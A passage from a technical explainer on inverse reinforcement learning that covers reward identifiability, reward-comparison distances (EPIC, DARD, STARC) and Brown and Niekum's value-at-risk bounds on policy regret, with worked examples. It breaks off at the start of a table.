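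The mud grid has the same feature. After the owner's first move, the learner had no reason to care whether the mud cost 3 or 6, since the detour was best either way. Suppose that building work now lengthens the detour from four steps to eight. Its value falls to $0.9^7\times 10=4.78$, and the direct route becomes optimal if the mud costs less than 4.22. The learner now needs to distinguish 3 from 6, and its expected regret rises from 0.14 to 0.83. A learner that had kept asking about the mud after its decision was settled would be better prepared. (How often agreement on a policy fails to carry over is a question for a later section.)

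Information gain is also appealing because it needs only the posterior and a model of how the person answers, whereas to calculate regret the learner has to specify the environment, where it will start and which policy it will follow. Information gain is also an upper bound on what the learner can find out about any decision, because the best policy and the regret of any given policy are functions of the reward, and data cannot carry more information about a function of $r$ than about $r$ itself. This bound may be far above what the learner needs, however, since a learner could gain a great deal of information about $r$ and still learn nothing about which policy is best.

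Reward-space measures can also require less computation. In the study by Bıyık and colleagues, the robot chose from 500,000 candidate questions. Scoring one of them takes only the feature totals of the two trajectories and the sampled weights, whereas calculating regret requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward. The difference is much smaller with demonstrations because the Boltzmann likelihood already contains $Q^*$, so the learner must solve a planning problem for each reward it considers to obtain the posterior. As Bajgar and colleagues note, Reward-EIG can reuse those $Q$-values, but so can a calculation of regret.

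### When behaviour identifies the reward

All this assumes that data can in fact pin the reward down. For a single agent in a single environment, they can't. Cao and colleagues study agents that maximise reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of their action choices. Such an agent chooses actions in proportion to $\exp(Q/\lambda)$, where $Q$ includes the entropy bonus on future choices, so $\lambda$ plays the role of $1/\beta$ in the Boltzmann model. Suppose that we know its policy $\pi$ exactly. Cao and colleagues prove that for every function $v$ of the state, the reward

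$$r(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly that policy, and that no other rewards do. The terms in $v$ are potential shaping with $\Phi=-v$, averaged over the next state. A count of dimensions gives the same answer. The reward has $|S||A|$ unknown numbers and the policy provides $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent ones, which leaves $|S|$ of them free.

A second agent with the same reward can remove this freedom if it has a different discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ or faces different transition probabilities $\tilde T$. Each agent's behaviour leaves its own family of possible adjustments to the reward, and only an adjustment that belongs to both families remains possible. Cao and colleagues call the two decision problems value-distinguishing if

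$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. In that case, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that any single reward explains them both.

We can see this in the two-state example from the first section. With $\gamma=0.9$, the original and shaped rewards both send the agent to $B$. With $\gamma=0.6$, the original reward still sends the agent to $B$, but the shaped one sends it to $A$, where it stays, because the shaping terms no longer cancel. To check the condition, we start with staying put, which gives $0.1\,w(s)=0.4\,\tilde w(s)$ in each state, so $\tilde w=w/4$. Substituting that into the equation for moving from $A$ to $B$ gives $0.75\,w(A)=0.75\,w(B)$, so $w$ is constant.

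Rolland and colleagues turn the condition into one a computer can check. Stacking the equations for all the actions gives a matrix with $2|S|$ columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. They also show that sometimes no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. For example, if the state includes something nobody can influence, such as the weather, an agent may value sunny days without this affecting its choices.

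The theorems also assume that the observer knows both policies exactly, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factors and $\lambda$. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies can grow when the equations are nearly degenerate. In the two-state example, finding $w(A)-w(B)$ involves dividing by $(\gamma-\tilde\gamma)/(1-\tilde\gamma)$, which is 0.75 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6 but only 0.09 for 0.9 and 0.89. Getting the discount factors wrong is worse, because the answer may look just as definite. In a toy problem with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) finds exactly one reward, up to a constant, for every pair of discount factors tried, but about 40% of those rewards generalise poorly to new tasks.

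### A unique answer by convention

With only one expert, a researcher can still get a unique reward by adding a rule for choosing among the candidates. Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward whose square has the smallest average over states and actions, using weights $\rho$ that the researcher picks. They estimate the expert's policy by maximum likelihood, then solve a least-squares problem for $v$.

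They show that if the action values are smooth of order $k$ in a $d$-dimensional state and the expert's trajectory mixes fast enough, the squared error of this least-squares reward after $N$ observations shrinks like $N^{-2k/(2k+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $k=2$, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and 11 times as much in ten. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can do much better in general.

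These are strong convergence rates, but the estimate converges to the least-squares reward, which need not be the expert's. For example, in a one-step problem with $\lambda=1$, two actions might be worth 10 and 12 to the expert. With equal weights, the least-squares rewards are −1 and 1. If the weights are the frequencies with which the expert takes each action, they are −1.76 and 0.24. Both pairs have the correct gap of 2, which is all that can be learned from the behaviour. In another state where the actions are worth 0 and 2, the expert behaves identically and the method returns the same numbers, so even infinite data would not show that the first state is better by 10.

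### Narrowing that the data did not do

The same thing can happen less visibly in a Bayesian analysis. Split the reward into a part $u$ that affects the likelihood and a part $z$, such as a shaping potential, that doesn't. The likelihood then cancels when we condition on $u$, leaving

$$p(z\mid u,D)=p(z\mid u).$$

Once we know $u$, the data provide no further information about $z$. If $u$ and $z$ are independent in the prior, $z$ keeps its prior distribution however much data we collect. If they are dependent, learning $u$ can also narrow $z$, but only through the dependence assumed in the prior. Information gain accounts for this correctly, because $I(D;r)=I(D;u)$. Posterior width is less reliable evidence of learning, since a posterior may be narrow in some direction only because the prior was.

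If all the demonstrations in the two-state example come from the agent with $\gamma=0.9$, only the prior can separate the original reward from the shaped one. Suppose the four reward values have independent Gaussian priors centred on zero. The squares of the original rewards sum to 5 and those of the shaped rewards to 185, so the prior favours the original. The odds are about 2.5 to 1 with a standard deviation of 10, and about 22,000 to 1 with a standard deviation of 3.

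Belomestny and colleagues also interpret their method as Bayesian, with Gaussian error bars on the recovered reward. They assume that a "residual" is Gaussian with mean zero, but this residual is the reward itself, so the assumption acts as a prior that rewards are small. The posterior covariance of the potential depends on the dynamics, the weights and the prior, but not on the demonstrations.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) rely on contraction more directly. They infer what a language model is optimising by comparing its outputs with those of a baseline model. They do this in rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and track the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which for a Gaussian is twice the entropy plus a constant. They take a steady fall as "concrete evidence" that the reward is becoming less ambiguous, while a rise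 would suggest to them conflicting data or misspecification.

But their own equations make a fall almost inevitable. They approximate the posterior by independent Gaussians, one per reward weight. Setting the derivative of their objective to zero gives the variance of weight $j$ after round $k$:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{k,j}^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{k-1,j}^2}+\alpha^2\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\,(\Delta\phi_{ij})^2$$

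Here $\alpha$ is a fixed sharpness parameter, $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the audited model's output wins comparison $i$, and $\Delta\phi_{ij}$ is the difference between the two outputs on feature $j$. The added term is never negative, whichever output wins. If the optimiser has converged, no variance can increase, even if the winners were random.

Treating the weights as independent causes a further problem when two features always change together, because the comparisons then provide information only about the sum of the two weights. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data add 99 to each weight's precision (the reciprocal of its variance). The difference between the weights should keep its prior variance of 2, but the independent approximation gives it a variance of 0.02. Bou and colleagues do have better evidence than contraction, since they retrain the baseline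 model on the inferred reward and report a fall in toxicity comparable to that from training on the true reward.

Refitting with a wider prior can help show how much of the posterior's narrowness comes from the data and how much from the prior. The posterior width hardly changes along directions in weight space that the data determine, but it grows with the prior along the others. The refit has to keep the correlations between weights, because an approximation that treats them as independent would make the difference in the last example look well determined under either prior.

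## The case for comparing rewards after removing differences that cannot affect behaviour

Entropy includes differences due to potential shaping. Demonstrations from one environment can't reveal these differences, and they don't affect the agent's choices as long as the discount factor stays the same. A measure of narrowing can leave them out if it uses a distance between reward functions that is zero whenever two rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling.

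### The average distance between two draws

A distance $d(R,R')$ compares two rewards, whereas a posterior may contain thousands. To get a measure of spread, we draw two rewards independently from the posterior $p$ and average the distance between them. With finitely many candidates, this is

$$\bar d(p)=\mathbb{E}_{R,R'\sim p}\big[d(R,R')\big]=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,d(R_i,R_j).$$

Ellis and colleagues score a posterior in this way. They want to know how closely the learner's rewards match the person's true reward, which nobody can observe, so they let a second draw from the posterior stand in for it. (They use the score to choose questions, which a later section takes up.)

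If any two different candidates were at distance 1, the average distance would be $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, the probability that two draws differ. Like entropy, this depends only on the probabilities, so any improvement on entropy has to come from the choice of $d$.

### How EPIC removes shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It has two steps. The first replaces each reward with a canonical form that is the same for every shaped version of it. Let $\bar R(s)=\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$, where the action $A$ and the next state $S'$ come independently from fixed distributions $\mathcal{D}_\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{D}_\mathcal{S}$. The canonical form is

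$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\bar R(s')-\bar R(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar R(S)\big],$$

with $S$ also drawn from $\mathcal{D}_\mathcal{S}$. If someone shapes $R$ with a potential $\Phi$, raising $\Phi(s)$ by 1 lowers the reward for every transition out of $s$ by 1. It also lowers $\bar R(s)$ by 1, and the formula subtracts $\bar R(s)$, so the two changes cancel. The same happens at $s'$, and the last term removes any constant.

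The two-state example from the first section shows the cancellation. The agent can stay or move, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and we treat the reward as depending only on the current and next states. With uniform distributions, the average reward for transitions starting in $A$ is 0.5 under the original reward and −5 under the shaped one. For transitions starting in $B$, the averages are 1 and 5.5.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
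|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1 | 0 | 0.275 |
| A to B | 0 | −10 | −0.275 |
| B to B | 2 | 2 | 1.225 |
| B to A | 0 | 9 | −1.225 |

The second step compares the canonical forms using the Pearson distance,

$$D_\rho(X,Y)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho(X,Y)}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so the doubled reward is also at distance 0 from the original. Without the canonical form, the original and shaped rewards would have a correlation of only 0.14 and a Pearson distance of 0.65.

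Suppose a posterior gives equal probability to the original, doubled and shaped rewards. Its entropy is 1.10 nats, but the average EPIC distance between two draws is zero. Now suppose the posterior is split evenly between the original reward and one that gives 2 for staying in $A$ and 1 for staying in $B$. Its entropy is lower, at 0.69 nats, but different behaviour is optimal under the two rewards. The EPIC distance between them is 0.54, so the average distance between two draws is 0.27.

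The average EPIC distance also never rises in expectation as evidence arrives. The Pearson distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two rewards after we centre each one and scale it to unit variance. The average Euclidean distance between two independent draws is concave in the distribution they come from, so the average EPIC distance is too. It is zero when the learner is certain. By Frankel and Kamenica's theorem, it is therefore the value of perfect information in some decision problem, though not necessarily the learner's.

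To calculate the correlation, we need a distribution over transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Any distribution will do in principle, but transitions that are unlikely under $\mathcal{D}$ have little effect on the correlation. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions and often use the trajectories of an agent that acts at random.

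Gleave and colleagues also tried two simpler distances. One correlates the total returns of whole episodes, but shaping can change that correlation arbitrarily when the starting state varies. The other searches for the closest pair of equivalent rewards, which took 31 hours on a set of comparisons that a rough version of EPIC finished in 17 seconds.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Unlike entropy, EPIC comes with a bound on regret. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be optimal policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$ in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Suppose that at every time step, neither policy makes any transition with more than $K$ times the probability that $\mathcal{D}$ gives it. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of following $\pi_B$ when $R_A$ is true is at most

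$$\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The 16 is the product of factors of 2, 2 and 4 when $\|R_A\|_2$ is the root-mean-square reward under $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}$ draws $s$, $a$ and $s'$ independently. The first 2 appears because regret compares two policies, as in the direct bound derived earlier, and the second because EPIC is half the distance between the normalised rewards. The 4 appears because the canonical form adds up four terms, each no larger on average than the reward itself.

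The bound depends on the transition probabilities only through $K$, so it applies to any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. It is also very loose. If every reward has magnitude $r$, no policy can lose more than $2r/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when $K \cdot D_{\text{EPIC}}$ is below 1/8. With uniform coverage, $K$ can be as large as $|S|^2|A|$, which is 405 in a grid with nine cells and five actions. At that value, the distance would have to be below about 0.0003.

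Even so, the bound shows how the average distance limits expected regret. If all the candidate rewards are scaled to the same norm $r$, a learner that draws one reward from its posterior and follows that reward's optimal policy has expected regret of at most $16Kr/(1-\gamma)$ times $\bar d(p)$. This follows from averaging the bound over the draw and over the true reward. The best policy for the posterior does at least as well, so the expected value of perfect information has the same upper bound.

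A large distance between two rewards does not guarantee high regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies get the same return, so regret is zero however far apart the rewards are. Any distance that doesn't depend on the environment has this limitation.

In *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024) use EPIC in a training objective. Given demonstrations from two experts with different priorities, they look for intermediate rewards by setting target distances that add up to the distance between two existing rewards. Their regret bound has an extra term for the mismatch between the coverage distribution and the transitions that the new policy makes, so a small EPIC distance alone doesn't make the bound small.

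### The maze experiment

The main experiment tests whether EPIC distance predicts how well a policy trained on a reward will do. In PointMaze, a simulated point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained reward models on synthetic data from the true reward, using four methods: regression on reward labels, comparisons between trajectories, and two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy against each other. They then trained new policies on each learned reward and scored them under the true reward. The table shows the distance from the true reward when the coverage distribution comes from a random agent, an expert, or a mixture of the two.

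| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.2 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance predicted the return well. The rewards ranked in the same order in every column, and no distance changed by as much as a factor of two. The nearest-point method was much less stable. Under that method, the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the comparison reward was with random coverage, but twice as far with expert coverage. The distances also predicted returns in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

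The AIRL results support comparing rewards directly instead of judging them by how a policy performs. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, so anyone relying on those policies would have approved the rewards. But a policy trained from scratch on the same rewards made different transitions, for which the rewards were wrong, and did very badly.

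The last row is a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to make their own method fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal, so a policy trained on it goes there. Random agents seldom reach that state and the expert has no reason to, so under either of those coverage distributions Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards. The mixture reveals the problem because the expert's actions take the agent around the wall and the random ones then take it away from the goal.

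### A rare action with large consequences

A one-step problem reproduces this failure with numbers we can check by hand. It has one state and $\gamma = 0$. Two ordinary actions have rewards of +1 and −1 and split almost all the coverage equally. A third action has coverage of one in a million, and its reward is +100 under $R_1$ and −100 under $R_2$.

With $\gamma = 0$ and a single state, the canonical form just subtracts the average reward, which is only 0.0001 in size. Each reward has a variance of about $1 + 10^{-6}\times 100^2 = 1.01$. The covariance is about $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$, so

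$$\rho\approx\frac{0.99}{1.01}=0.980,\qquad D_{\text{EPIC}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1-0.980}{2}}\approx 0.10.$$

The comparison reward in the maze had this same distance under expert coverage, and training on that reward produced a good policy. But here the rare action is optimal under $R_1$, and its reward under $R_2$ is −100, while the best action's is +1. The regret is 101, the largest possible under $R_2$. The regret bound still holds because $K$ is a million here, but it only limits the regret to about 1.6 million.

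If the rare action has coverage $\varepsilon$ and reward $\pm M$, the distance is approximately $\sqrt{\varepsilon M^2/(1+\varepsilon M^2)}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, while the regret is $M+1$. Cutting the coverage to one in a hundred million lowers the distance to 0.01 and leaves the regret at 101, so no fixed threshold for EPIC distance is safe for every coverage distribution. Estimating the distance from samples adds to the problem, because a sample of 10,000 transitions has at least a 99% chance of missing the rare action, which makes the estimated distance exactly zero.

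Giving the rare action more coverage raises the distance to 0.71 at one in ten thousand, and to more than 0.99 at one in a hundred or when all three actions are equally likely. In a large environment we can't cover everything equally, but we could add the transitions made by the optimal policies of rewards sampled from the posterior. In this example, that would immediately add the rare action to the sample. However, we would have to find those policies, which EPIC was meant to avoid.

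Changing the norm also works. If we divide each reward by its largest absolute value and then take the largest difference between them, the distance is 2, the largest possible, and it doesn't depend on coverage. The direct bound on regret derived earlier also uses the largest difference. For $R_1$ and $R_2$ that difference is 200, so the bound is 400, much closer to the actual regret of 101. But calculating a maximum requires finding the transition where it occurs.

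### Keeping to plausible transitions

Broad coverage is harder when the rewards are neural networks. To calculate $\bar R(s)$, EPIC pairs each state with next states chosen independently of it, and most of the resulting transitions are physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward was never trained on such transitions, so its output for them may be arbitrary, and EPIC includes that output in the canonical form.

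Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model $T$ of the environment:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a state that the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ one that it could reach from $s'$. Shaping terms still cancel. The last term can pair states $S'$ and $S''$ that no single step connects, but they are usually close together. DARD then takes the Pearson distance as before.

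Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulations, one in which an agent has to avoid bouncing balls and one in which a robot arm reaches for a target. In each, they learned one reward by regression and one from comparisons. These are the distances from the true reward under random coverage, averaged over five runs:

| Environment | Learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy |
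|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls | Comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Robot arm | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Robot arm | Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

With bouncing balls, EPIC places both learned rewards almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be, although the regression reward trains a policy as good as one trained on a shaped version of the true reward. When Wulfe and colleagues retrained the regression model with EPIC's impossible transitions included, its EPIC distance fell to 0.014, which confirms that those transitions caused the high distance. With the robot arm, EPIC ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly, but their distances are close, at 0.050 and 0.064, even though one policy earns less than half as much as the other.

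DARD needs an accurate model of the environment, and the environment mustn't change much afterwards. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when nearby transitions all have similar rewards, as in robotics with short time steps, because noise in the learned reward then obscures the differences. DARD doesn't help with the rare action either, because its canonical form there differs from EPIC's only by a constant. Adding a constant doesn't change the correlation, so the distance is still 0.10.

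### STARC and regret relative to what is achievable

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances between rewards, designed to track regret in a known environment. Each distance is computed in three steps. The first puts each reward into a canonical form, which removes potential shaping and any rearrangement of reward among next states that leaves the expected reward of each action unchanged. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both is equivalent to a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. This step also removes rewards for impossible transitions. The second step divides the canonical form by its size under some norm, and the third measures the distance between the results.

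One canonical form that they propose is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi_R(S')\big]-V^\pi_R(s)$$

for any fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random. It measures how much the agent gains by taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. In the two-state example, with $\pi$ choosing at random, it gives the same four numbers as EPIC.

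Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $R_i$, averaged over starting states. Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

The left side is the loss, under $R_1$, from letting $R_2$ choose between the two policies. The bracket is the achievable range, the gap between the best and worst any policy can do. A distance is complete if, for some positive constant $L$, some pair of policies always has a loss of at least $L$ times the range times the distance. So if a sound distance is small, the relative loss is guaranteed to be small, and if a complete distance is large, a large relative loss is possible.

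Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. A policy's value is the sum over transitions of each transition's reward times how often the policy makes it, with later visits discounted. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of visit frequencies. The worst relative loss depends on the angle between two rewards' directions, and STARC distances are equivalent to that angle, which explains both results.

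EPIC is not sound in this sense. The proof starts with two exactly opposite rewards, which are scaled down and given the same large added component, one that has no effect in the actual environment. After normalisation, this shared component dominates and the rewards look nearly identical, although the relative loss is still 100%.

For instance, let $\gamma = 0$, and let action $a$ always lead to state 1 and action $b$ to state 2. $R_1$ gives 1 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, and $R_2$ gives the reverse. Both also assign $M$ to taking $a$ and reaching state 2, and $-M$ to taking $b$ and reaching state 1, neither of which ever happens. With uniform coverage, the EPIC distance is $1/\sqrt{1+M^2}$, which is 0.10 for $M=10$ and 0.01 for $M=100$. Yet following $R_1$'s optimal policy under $R_2$ gives a regret of 2, the full range of achievable returns. The regret bound for EPIC still holds because it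 is also proportional to $\|R_A\|_2$, which grows as fast as the distance shrinks. From a known starting state, the bound stays at about 90 for every $M$.

EPIC's defenders can reply that it needs no transition model, and that ignoring impossible transitions is only safe if they stay impossible. If the actions in this example started to misfire more than one time in eleven, $a$ would be optimal under both rewards with $M = 10$, and the short distance between them would be justified. Skalse and colleagues don't think their canonical form's dependence on the environment is a meaningful limitation, because it requires only sampled transitions, which can come from whichever environment the agent will face. That answers the objection when the later environment can be sampled. Otherwise, EPIC's weaker guarantee covers more cases.

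EPIC can also overstate differences. Suppose an agent gets reward only for taking a certain action in a certain state. $R_1$ gives 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.1 if it moves to another, while $R_2$ gives 0.1 for staying and 1 for moving. In any environment, the agent should take that action as often as possible under either reward, with earlier occasions counting more. The two rewards therefore rank all policies identically, yet their EPIC distance is above zero.

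Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance with the same norm. Summing absolute differences instead of squares raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The choice of norm mattered more for EPIC's canonical form, whose correlation fell to 0.052 under one combination of maximum norms. A maximum norm can therefore predict typical regret poorly, even though it exposes differences in a rare action.

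Soundness doesn't determine which norm to use either, because the theorem guarantees that a constant $U$ exists but not that it is small. The rare-action example has only one state, so reward can't be rearranged among next states, and EPIC is a STARC distance there. It is therefore sound in that example, but if the rare action's reward is ±1.01 instead of ±100, the relative loss is still 100% and the distance is only 0.001, so $U$ must be about 1,000 or more.

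Estimating zero distance accurately matters more for judging a posterior than for ranking rewards. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance by sampling in the robot-arm environment, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of it, whose real distance is zero, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the exact opposite. They suggest that the calculation counts noise as difference. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but a posterior whose remaining rewards differed only by shaping could appear to have a spread of 0.9.

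### What the average leaves out

The one-step cases from the second section test the average distance as a measure of spread. In case A, where action $a$ is always better, every candidate reward has the same normalised form, so the average distance is zero, like the regret. The average distance is clearly a better measure here than the entropy, which is 4.6 nats.

With two actions and equal coverage, two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank the actions the same way and 1 if they don't. The average distance is then the probability that two draws rank the actions differently, which is 0.5 in case B and 0.095 in case C. The size of the payoffs doesn't affect this average. In case C, acting gains 1 with probability 0.95 and loses 1,000 otherwise. If we raise the gain from 1 to 50, doing nothing is still the best choice, but its expected regret rises from 0.95 to 47.5 while the average distance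 stays at 0.095.

Ignoring scale is right when we compare two rewards, but the relative scale of the candidates matters when a learner has to choose one policy for a whole posterior. A candidate under which the learner could lose 1,000 should count for more than one under which it could gain 1, but EPIC and STARC normalise both to the same scale.

The average can also be too large. If three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0 under one reward and 2, 0 and 1 under another, the best action is the same. With equal coverage, the EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.5, so an even split between them has an average distance of 0.25 but no regret. STARC distances are above zero here as well, because they are zero only if two rewards rank all policies identically. (The difference would matter if the best action became unavailable.)

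We can restore the stakes by multiplying each distance by the achievable range of the reward that we treat as true. In case C, with its original payoffs, this gives

$$0.95\times0.05\times1+0.05\times0.95\times1{,}000=47.55,$$

which is exactly the expected regret of a learner that draws one reward from its posterior and acts on it. For doing nothing it is only 0.95. A weighted distance between rewards can therefore measure loss, but the loss depends on which policy the learner follows, and a distance between pairs of rewards doesn't include that policy.

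## The case for bounding the loss of the policy that will be used

Brown and Niekum start from a particular policy and ask how much it might lose under the rewards that remain plausible given the data. Their motivating example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before the hospital uses it, someone should be able to bound, with high confidence, how much worse its policy is than the best policy for what the demonstrators wanted. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

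### From posterior samples to a bound on regret

The method needs a model or simulator of the environment, a set of demonstrations and a policy $\pi$ to evaluate. The policy can come from anywhere, though it will usually be the apprentice policy. Brown and Niekum draw $N$ rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$ from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. For each one they find the best policy by planning and calculate $Z_i$, the regret of $\pi$ under $R_i$. These numbers are samples from the posterior distribution of regret. The target is the value-at-risk of that distribution at level $\alpha$, the lowest level that regret stays within with probability at least $\alpha$:

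$$\nu_\alpha(Z)=\inf\{z: P(Z\le z)\ge\alpha\}$$

The next step is to sort the samples into ascending order, $Y_1\le Y_2\le\dots\le Y_N$. With 1,000 samples, the obvious estimate of the 0.95 value-at-risk is the 950th, but it is about as likely to fall below the true quantile as above it. Brown and Niekum therefore go slightly further up the list and report $Y_k$, where

$$k=\Big\lceil N\alpha+z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\Big\rceil$$

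and $z$ is the standard normal quantile for the confidence wanted (1.645 for 95%). The formula works because the number of samples below the true quantile has a binomial distribution with mean $N\alpha$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, which is close to normal when $N$ is large. For $N=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.95$, the mean is 950 and the standard deviation is 6.89, so

$$k=\lceil 950+11.34-0.5\rceil=961.$$

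The bound is the 961st smallest regret. (The exact binomial calculation gives this value about 94% confidence, so a strict 95% would take the 962nd.)

The two 95% levels in this example measure different things. The level $\alpha$ concerns the posterior. Up to 5% of the posterior probability can lie on rewards under which the regret exceeds the value-at-risk, and drawing more samples doesn't change that. The confidence level concerns sampling error, the possibility that the 961st sample lies below the true quantile. More samples reduce this error. With 100,000 samples, $k$ is 95,113, so the margin above the plain quantile shrinks from 1.1% of the samples to 0.11%. With fewer than 59 independent samples, even the largest one doesn't give 95% confidence.

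The mud grid is small enough to skip the sampling. After one demonstration, the mud still has an 8% probability of being harmless, in which case the detour loses 1.71, so the detour's 0.95 value-at-risk is 1.71. If the owner makes the same first move again, that probability falls to about 1.5% and the value-at-risk drops to zero. Entropy falls only from 0.91 to 0.73 nats, because it is still very unclear whether the mud's penalty is 3 or 6. A learner that tracks value-at-risk would therefore stop asking about the mud, while one that tracks entropy would continue.

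### Random gridworlds and a motorway

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random worlds of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight kinds of terrain with unknown rewards, and a move went in the intended direction 70% of the time. For policies produced by an older imitation-learning algorithm, they compared their bound with one published by Syed and Schapire in 2008. The older bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, in this case the demonstrator's average visits to each terrain. The table shows the average limit on regret, at 95% confidence:

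| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of worlds where it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 value-at-risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99 value-at-risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Hoeffding-style | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1, so the rewards of two cells never differ by more than 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, no policy can lose more than 10, so the Hoeffding-style bound is uninformative until there are about 200 demonstrations. It needs 23,146 demonstrations to match the 0.95 value-at-risk bound from a single demonstration.

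The comparison slightly favours the newer method because the two bounds guarantee different things. The Hoeffding-style bound limits the loss relative to the demonstrator whatever the true reward is. The loss can exceed the value-at-risk bound under rewards that hold 5% of the posterior probability, and that bound also relies on the prior and the model of the demonstrator. The prior and the model were both close to the truth in these worlds, because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random and used a planner to produce the demonstrations. When they made a fifth of the demonstrator's steps random but told the learner to expect near-perfect behaviour, the value-at-risk bound was often too low. The next section discusses this kind of failure.

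A bound is most useful if it also works for bad policies. Brown and Niekum took optimal policies and put a wrong action in up to 64 of the 81 states. The bounds exceeded the true regret at least 95% of the time after nine demonstrations, but only the 0.99 value-at-risk bound was that reliable after one.

Brown and Niekum's second test was a simulated motorway, where a car moving faster than the traffic has to change lanes to avoid collisions. The learner received one 100-step demonstration, in which the car changed lanes at random without hitting anything or leaving the road. They then bounded the regret of three ready-made policies. The worst-case bound in the table allows any reward whose weights have absolute values summing to 1, so it equals the largest difference, for any single feature, between how often the policy and the demonstration encounter it.

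| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 0.95 value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
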